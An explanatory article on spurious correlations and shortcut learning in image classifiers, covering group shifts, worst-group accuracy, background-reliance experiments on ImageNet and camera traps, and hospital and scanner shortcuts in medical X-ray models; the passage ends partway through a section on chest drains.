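# Spurious correlations and distribution shift in image classifiers, and the evaluation of debiasing methods

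## What is a spurious correlation in image classification?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers collect images with known labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until the model reproduces those labels. A spurious correlation is an association in the training images between the label and something that the label does not describe. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model that labels an image "cow" when it detects grass will get most cow pictures right but will misclassify a cow on a beach.

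The core feature is what the label describes, here the animal. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data, but that association may change elsewhere. If a trained model uses the background to predict the label, the background has become a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes correlations in the data from shortcuts in the model, and traces the correlations to two sources. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how the images were collected, for instance if every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does.

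### Ordinary training, and why a random test set misses shortcuts

Let x be an image, y its label and f the classifier. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) gives a number for how bad a prediction is. Developers would like to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of images and labels, p(x, y). They never have the whole population, so they minimise the average over the n training images they do have:

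R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a classifier. Every image counts equally in the average loss, and the formula does not distinguish the cow from the grass, so the classifier can learn to use any feature that lowers the average.

Developers usually test a classifier by splitting their images at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then follow the same distribution. This is a good way to detect memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training images will fail on new ones. But it works poorly for shortcuts, because if cows tend to appear with grass in the training images, they will in the test images too.

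Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy example of the problem. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted the class. At least three rules fit the original data, since the images could be classified by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). All three rules score well on a random test split, so a high score doesn't show which one the network has learned. Telling them apart requires images from a different distribution, with the positions or sizes scrambled.

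*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the problem to shuffling data. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular dataset derived from it, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This removed the differences between writers, which were evidence of which patterns are stable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out a similar problem with validation data, which often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Average accuracy therefore stays high throughout model selection and overstates how well the chosen model will generalise.

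### Cows, camels and groups

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about cows in pastures and camels in deserts. As a numerical example, suppose a training set has 1,000 cows, 95% of them on grass, and 1,000 camels, 95% of them on sand. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

A group, written g = (y, a), is the set of all images that share the label y and the value a of the spurious attribute. For example, two animal labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

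| Group | Images in training data | Background independent of animal | Association reversed | Accuracy of the background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 500 | 50 | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 500 | 950 | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 500 | 50 | 100% |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 500 | 950 | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 50% | 5% | |

On images like the training data, the classifier gets 1,900 of 2,000 right. It misclassifies every image in the minority groups, cows on sand and camels on grass, which are rare and break the association. Accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, when the background is independent of the animal, and to 5% when the association reverses. Overall accuracy changes because the number of images in each group changes, while the classifier and its accuracy within each group stay the same.

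Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the images, q(g). A minority group in this example has a share of 2.5%, so a classifier that gets every image in it wrong loses only 2.5 points. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 0% for the background classifier. Another classifier might use only the animal and be right 90% of the time in every group. A developer who ranks the two by average accuracy on a random test split will pick the background classifier, 95% to 90%, while one who ranks them by worst-group accuracy will pick the animal classifier, 90% to 0%.

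Worst-group accuracy matters partly because it is the lowest average accuracy that any change in the group proportions can produce. Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by those proportions. A weighted mean cannot be lower than its lowest member, and it equals that member when all the weight falls there. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) state the result for expected loss in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and the same argument applies to accuracy.

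Real classifiers rarely ignore the core feature entirely, so their gaps are smaller than in the example, though still large. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious attribute. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the same kind of network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

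A random test split of the cow and camel images still contains minority images, about 5% of the total. Anyone with group labels, which record the group each image belongs to, can sort the test images by group and find the failure. Without group labels, the average accuracy hides it. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the minority groups would be empty, and no amount of such data would expose the shortcut.

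### What changes in the shift, and what stays fixed

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which people test or use the model. The shift in the cow example has a simple form. The training distribution is a mixture of groups:

p(x, y) = Σₐ q(y, a) p(x | y, a)

Here q(y, a), or q(g), is the share of each group, and p(x | y, a), or p(x | g), is the distribution of images within a group, such as images of cows on grass. After the shift, new shares q′(g) replace q(g), while p(x | g) stays the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call this subpopulation shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe a similar shift, in which a data collector, knowingly or not, picks a new joint distribution of labels and attributes, while the process that turns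 labels and attributes into pixels is the same for training and test data.

Label shift, a better-known kind of distribution shift, changes the proportions of the labels but not p(x | y), the distribution of images within each label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier built in August from X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January the same classifier flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in the summer. In the cow example, by contrast, half of the animals are cows in every column of the table, but the typical picture of a cow changes.

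Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, while the probability of a label given the image, p(y | x), stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cats and dogs from photographs and is then tested only on cartoons. The cow example is technically covariate shift if the animal is always recognisable, because the full image then determines the label and p(y | x) stays fixed. Even so, a classifier that uses only the background becomes less accurate, because the probability of "cow" given grass has dropped from 95% to 50%, or to 5%.

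With blurred pictures even p(y | x) moves. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to split it into a factor for the core features, a factor for the attribute and a factor for the label:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

If a picture of an animal on grass is too blurred to give any information about the animal itself, the core factor is 1. In the training data, grass appears behind 95% of cows but only half of all animals, so the attribute factor is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. With P(cow) at 0.5, the probability that the picture shows a cow is 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95. If background and animal are independent, the attribute factor is 1 and the probability is 0.5. If the association reverses, the factor is 0.1 and the probability is 0.05. Guessing "cow" from the grass in a blurred picture is therefore right on images like the training data, but becomes a mistake when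 the proportions change.

Spurious correlation is one of several kinds of change in group proportions. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from class imbalance (few camels in the training data), attribute imbalance (few pictures on sand, whatever the animal) and attribute generalisation, where some background, such as snow, never appears in the training data. Real datasets often combine several of these.

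The assumption that p(x | g) stays fixed can fail. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that it is most likely to fail for minority groups, because they are small. Fifty images of cows on sand might all come from two beaches, and the next cow on sand could look very different. When Jo and colleagues re-split standard benchmarks so that the minority groups differed between training and test data, existing robust training methods did badly. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under changes in group proportions only if the distribution within each group stays the same.

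### The senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that two things go together by chance or because a third thing affects both. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that defined spurious correlations causally. In 126 papers, "spurious" meant that the correlation does not generalise to new data; in 104, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 80, that relying on it does harm; and in 53, that a human would not use it. A paper could count under several headings.

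A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it is also stable, so it would be useful for predicting the tide.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. For example, if 80% of cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference suggests that the association between cows and pasture is unstable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this idea by defining core features as those with the same distribution given the label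 in training and test data, and spurious features as those whose distribution given the label differs. Bell and Wang object that someone still has to choose the test data. No classifier generalises to every possible distribution, and a correlation that holds in another city may not hold on another continent.

Whether a correlation is unwanted depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy the spurious one. They also dispute defining spurious attributes by the strength of their correlation with the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a spurious attribute can match the label perfectly in a dataset, and they are surely right that this would make it more dangerous.

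For testing image classifiers, it is useful to call the correlation between an attribute and a label spurious when the label doesn't describe the attribute and their association may change. This definition doesn't determine whether a developer should remove the attribute's influence, which depends on causal questions that we can't answer from the correlation alone.

The resulting failure also has several names. "Clever Hans behaviour" refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces, and could not answer when it could not see them. Steinmann and colleagues treat that term, "shortcut" and "confounder" as descriptions of one underlying problem. Delzer and Bender complain that the research communities behind the different names share a goal but mostly cite their own members. "Confounder" is the name most likely to mislead, because in causal statistics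 it means a common cause of two variables, whereas Delzer and Bender apply it to the distracting feature itself, such as a watermark on the image.

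## Do classifiers of everyday photographs rely on backgrounds?

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tried the cow example on ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". A few hand-picked pictures can't show how common such failures are. Measuring that requires a large set of photographs in which the surroundings change and the animals stay the same.

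### Camera traps at familiar and new locations

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. No photographer chooses the framing, and all the pictures from one location have nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier, Inception-v3, on images from ten of the locations to identify the animal as one of 15 kinds, such as coyote or bird. They then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same ten locations, and on pictures from nine new locations.

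The classifier got 19.1% of images wrong at locations in its training data and 41.0% at new ones. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. More training images from the same locations would not have helped much. In a version of the experiment that used crops of the animals, quadrupling the number of training images per location raised accuracy at new locations by less than three points.

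A classifier trained and tested on the crops had an error of 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11.5, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. A crop keeps some background around the animal, and a new location can also bring a different camera, lighting and viewing angle. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers fail in new surroundings, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure comes from using the background as a shortcut.

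Performance fell less for detectors, which draw a box around each animal. Their mean average precision, a standard score out of 100, fell from about 77 to about 71. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed running a general animal detector first and classifying what it finds. They warned that a classifier's accuracy in a new region can fall "catastrophically", partly because of the backgrounds and partly because of species missing from its training data. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the Terra Incognita photographs with pictures from the Serengeti to test wildlife classifiers across continents.

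### ImageNet-9: the same object on different backgrounds

To isolate the background's effect, an experimenter has to change the background and leave the object alone. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image classifiers. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups some of these photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

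They then made background-only images by deleting the rectangle around each object and filling the hole with copies of a strip from the surrounding background, which also removed the object's outline. To make composites, they traced the object with an algorithm called GrabCut and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class (a dog on another dog's background) or from a class picked at random.

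The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on each of three versions of the data. Random guessing would get 11%.

| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on composites with same-class backgrounds | Trained on composites with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on a same-class background | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
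| Object on a random background | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Background alone | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

A network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on backgrounds reached about 50% on new backgrounds. Backgrounds therefore carry substantial information about the class, but this result doesn't show that a network uses that information when the object is also visible. The 40.5% in the table is slightly stronger evidence, because that network learned the association from ordinary photographs. But "fish" is a reasonable guess for a picture of empty water when the picture has no other clues.

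The composites are better evidence of harmful reliance because every one contains the object. A network trained on the original photographs scored 73.8% on composites with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on composites with random backgrounds. The same network scored 86.0% on the untouched photographs, but cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy, so the right comparison is between the two kinds of composite. Xiao and colleagues call the difference between them the background gap. It was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on a larger version of the nine-class data, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helped. Finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

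Xiao and colleagues also report that the network trained on original photographs needed the background to classify 35% of images correctly. They counted images that the network classified correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. This figure probably overstates how often the network needed the background, since some of those errors must come from the cutting and pasting.

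In another test, the researchers searched for the background most likely to mislead the classifier about each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. One background from an insect picture led it to answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. A background can therefore override a visible object, but searching for the worst case doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. It seems to be rare in unaltered photographs. For only about 3% of the test images, the classifier gave the same wrong answer to the full picture and to its background alone, yet got the object right on a random background.

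### Is it a mistake to use context?

Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted, as with the blurred animal on grass. On this view, it is sensible for a classifier to rely on backgrounds when they are informative, and it loses accuracy on random backgrounds because the experimenter has made them uninformative.

The objection holds for background-only tests but is weaker for the composites, where the object is usually easy to recognise. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues think the classifiers rely on backgrounds more than people do with the same images, though they infer this rather than measure human performance.

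The table also suggests that, on these images, giving up the background costs very little. At first sight the cost looks large, because training on random backgrounds lowers accuracy on original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. But a network trained on composites with same-class backgrounds, which can still learn from the background, gets only 75.0%. Most of the loss therefore comes from training on cut-and-pasted pictures, and less than two points from losing the background as a clue. In return, accuracy on random backgrounds rises by 20 points, from 51.4% to 71.5%. (Whether ImageNet-9 is also a valid test of debiasing methods is a separate question.)

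### Searching ImageNet for spurious features

ImageNet-9 treats everything outside the object as one thing, so it can't show whether a class depends on a particular nearby object. Nobody can list all such dependencies for 1,000 classes in advance, so two groups of researchers started from a trained network and asked people to judge what it had learned. The groups used different tests for calling a feature spurious, so their counts of spurious features mean different things.

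*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Singla and Feizi used a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to the image, because individual neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contributed most, on average, to predicting the class. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background.

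Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious by this rule, and they occurred in 93 classes. For each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The rule depends only on where the feature is, not on whether the association might change or whether the feature ever causes an error.

To find out whether ordinary classifiers use these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions, mild enough to leave the content recognisable. On pictures of drakes (male ducks), a standard ResNet-50 with 95.4% accuracy lost at least 41.5 points when the noise covered a spurious region such as the water, and at most 4.6 points when it covered a core region such as the bird's head. This shows that the network's answer depended on the water, though not what it would do with a drake on a lawn. Drakes were an extreme case. Across classes, four standard networks lost about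 as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, accept that a classifier may use context to become more confident, as people do. They apply a stricter test, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful for the class "hummingbird" if the classifier labels pictures of feeders with no birds as "hummingbird".

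Their search also starts from the last hidden layer of a robust network. Let φⱼ(x) be the activation of neuron j for image x, and wₖⱼ the weight from that neuron to class k. The network's score for the class is

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

where bₖ is a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues take the products wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) for all the training images of the class and apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They call this neural PCA. It lets them rewrite the score as a sum of contributions from the components:

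fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

Here αₗ(x) is how much component l adds to the score of class k for image x. A component often corresponds to a subset of the training images. One component for "hummingbird" corresponds to images with a feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%.

For each component, a computer starts from a plain grey image and alters it to increase αₗ. A person then marks the component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest αₗ all show that same thing, and the heatmaps fall mostly outside the class object. Going through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues count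 630 features in 357 classes from a later search with the Salient ImageNet approach, but that search missed the feeder, the graffiti and the leaves.

Neuhaus and colleagues then checked their findings on real photographs. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 pictures that contained the feature but not the object. These pictures make up the Spurious ImageNet dataset. They scored each classifier by AUC. For hummingbirds and feeders, this is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" score to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of a feeder without one. A classifier that ignored the feeder should score close to 1. Over the 100 features, the robust network averaged 0.63, and ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network trained only on ImageNet, averaged 0.80.

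These scores can't show how often classifiers label an empty feeder "hummingbird" in general, because the dataset includes a picture only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already got it wrong in the expected way. A standard ImageNet classifier also has no "none of these" option. If a picture shows only a feeder, and "feeder" is not on the list of labels, "hummingbird" may be the least wrong label available.

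The most convincing examples are those where the correct label was one of the classes available to the classifier. Neuhaus and colleagues show pictures of bees on a feeder that four classifiers label "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The classifiers also label many fountains "fireboat", because water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in the training data. In both cases, the spurious feature determines the label even though the correct object is visible.

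### Newer classifiers

More accurate classifiers tend to depend less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found that as ImageNet accuracy rose, networks got better at classifying backgrounds alone, but the accuracy gap between images with same-class backgrounds and those with random backgrounds narrowed. Broader training data seem to help too. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised its Spurious ImageNet score from 0.80 to 0.91. Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are separate classes in that collection. However, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained badly affected. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the training routine can make a large difference even with the same architecture, though it does not check its measure against known spurious features.

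The problem persisted in late 2026. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 63% to 89%. Li cut out eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to assign one background to each kind of object, then tested that assignment on the other half with new photographs. Among 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, mean accuracy was 50.3% with random assignment and 43.7% with the hardest one. Pasting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The weakest classifiers lost the most accuracy, and those trained on data beyond the standard ImageNet set lost less than the others.

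Most of the loss in accuracy came from two combinations. Accuracy fell by 23 points for airplanes on buildings and by 14 points for trucks on the sea. A truck on the sea is unusual, but buildings appear in 37% of the airplane pictures in COCO, the collection Li used, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. Buildings may also make the object harder to pick out, or count as evidence for some other vehicle. Li also found that hardly any background gave higher accuracy than plain grey, and even the sky lowered accuracy on airplanes by about five points.

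Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between objects and backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted other objects that ranged from closely related to the original one to completely unrelated. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most related objects to the least related, and the downward trend appeared in all 35 models tested, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. The trend persisted when they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it.

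Bersch and colleagues measured how related two classes are by their similarity in the final layers of ten trained classifiers. The curve had a different shape when they used WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of concepts, so the steady decline in accuracy depends on measuring similarity with classifiers. The decline is also an average over backgrounds. For a minority of them, more often scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose as the inserted object became less related.

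The same experiment is further evidence that backgrounds hold substantial information. Six representative models named the missing object from the filled-in background 13.3% of the time, with 1,000 classes to choose from. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs, though part of that loss may come from cutting the object out.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them, make it harder to see where the evidence for a class comes from. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that two such models showed evidence for the correct class in background regions of about 90% of ordinary images. This evidence dropped when the experimenters covered the object, so much of it had spread from the object to the patches around it. A heatmap would therefore exaggerate the models' reliance on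 the background.

Bersch and colleagues examined the internals of a vision transformer to find out why it misclassifies objects on mismatched backgrounds. In some errors, many patches still indicated the right object, and the correct class was nearly always among the model's top five answers. A rule that promoted the second-ranked class in suitable cases raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule. However, most of the accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds came from images where few patches indicated the object.

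## Which shortcuts have medical image classifiers used?

A chest X-ray carries traces of where and how a hospital took it. Technicians put a metal "L" or "R" in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, scanners differ in contrast and noise, and tubes and wires show what treatment the patient has had. These traces often correlate with a diagnosis because hospitals don't choose scanners or treatments at random. For example, patients too ill to leave their beds get their X-rays from portable machines.

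### Hospitals and scanners

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The difference arose partly because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and partly because the labelling methods differed. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from the radiologists' reports. The Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

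A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone (0.805) and the NIH X-rays alone (0.733). The combined score was higher because AUC compares pairs of patients, and in about three quarters of the combined pairs, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

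A second network, trained to name the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers helped, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 73% of the regions in an image were each enough alone to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Even so, a network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that information to detect pneumonia, and accuracy may drop at a new hospital because the patients or labels differ. Zech and colleagues therefore built five versions of the data that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. Each version had 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

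| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network's AUC was on new images from the same hospitals, but its AUC on images from Indiana did not rise. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made the network less accurate in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

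A classifier trained at a single hospital could still use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

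Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined a wider range of possible shortcuts. They gathered 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also recorded five facts about each patient, such as age and any recent fall, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner and whether the order was marked as a priority. Classifiers predicted all 19 facts from the image better than chance, and identified the scanner model perfectly. They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

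To find out where the 0.78 came from, the researchers tested the same fracture classifier on different test sets. They matched patients with fractures to similar patients without them, so that the matched variables no longer predicted a fracture. The AUC was 0.76 after matching on age and sex, and 0.67 after matching on all the patient variables. When they also matched on the hospital variables, it fell to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than chance. A random test set of about the same size gave 0.77, so the smaller sample does not explain the fall. A model that used the hospital variables and no X-rays reached 0.89.

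This fracture classifier was a weak logistic regression on features that a network had learned from everyday photographs. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a much better hip fracture detector, which Gale and colleagues had developed with X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients, although fewer variables were available for matching. A detector that recognises the fracture itself apparently relies less on information about the scanner.

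Even two scanners of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. They used two devices of the same model and images of the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that causes leg pain. After the researchers corrected for broken sensors, noise and differences in depth, a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 from a patch of only 3 by 3 millimetres.

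Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on data in which they controlled the correlation φ between device and disease. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and equal numbers of images from each device, a φ of 0.5 means that three quarters of the sick people were scanned on one device and three quarters of the healthy people on the other. A classifier trained at a φ of 0.5 did well on test data with the same correlation, but steadily worse as the correlation in the test data weakened and then reversed. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the devices. A classifier trained at a φ of 0.25 already showed the bias, while one trained on uncorrelated data did about equally well in every test.

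Because the researchers set the correlations themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often such correlations arise in practice. The two devices were also different versions of the model, only one of them with European certification, so some of the difference may come from the version. Bender and colleagues add that the risk depends on how hard the disease is to recognise compared with the device. In their data the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77, which fits the contrast between the two hip fracture detectors. (Patient sex can be a shortcut in these images too, as Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, reported.)

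### Pooled datasets and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, public X-rays of infected patients were scarce. Many developers took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections perfectly predicted the label. A random test split can't expose this shortcut because the test images contain the same differences.

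DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used the same approach to see what such detectors learn. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, the public version of the NIH collection, which has 112,120 X-rays and labels for 14 findings. A network trained on these images did well on new ones from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also performed much worse on the first dataset. In the Spanish data, positive and negative images came from the same region, but the negatives were from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

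DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks generalised no better. Because some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, they tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

To identify the shortcuts, the researchers used heatmaps, which often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. They then edited the X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where positive images tended to show them, and the odds rose about 700-fold. They compared each edit with 1,000 edits to random patches of the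 same size, and at most a handful of those had as large an effect. This is good evidence that markers and posture affected the network's answer in these images, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how often they determined it.

*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports a more extreme failure in a network that had learned to separate COVID-19 images from normal NIH X-rays. When the normal X-rays came from a different collection, the network still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 images, but its specificity, the share of normal X-rays it classified correctly, was zero. A network would behave this way if it had learned to label any image from outside the NIH collection as COVID-19.

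Testing on outside data catches a shortcut only if the association changes there. DeGrave and colleagues found that posture differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so it could raise a detector's score even in the external test. They conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. That seems plausible, but they inferred the share rather than measuring it. A year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

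### Traces of treatment and suspicion

Some associations are the same at nearly every hospital because they come from ordinary medical practice. A pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can be fatal. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, so many X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show a drain, which is usually easier to see than the pneumothorax.

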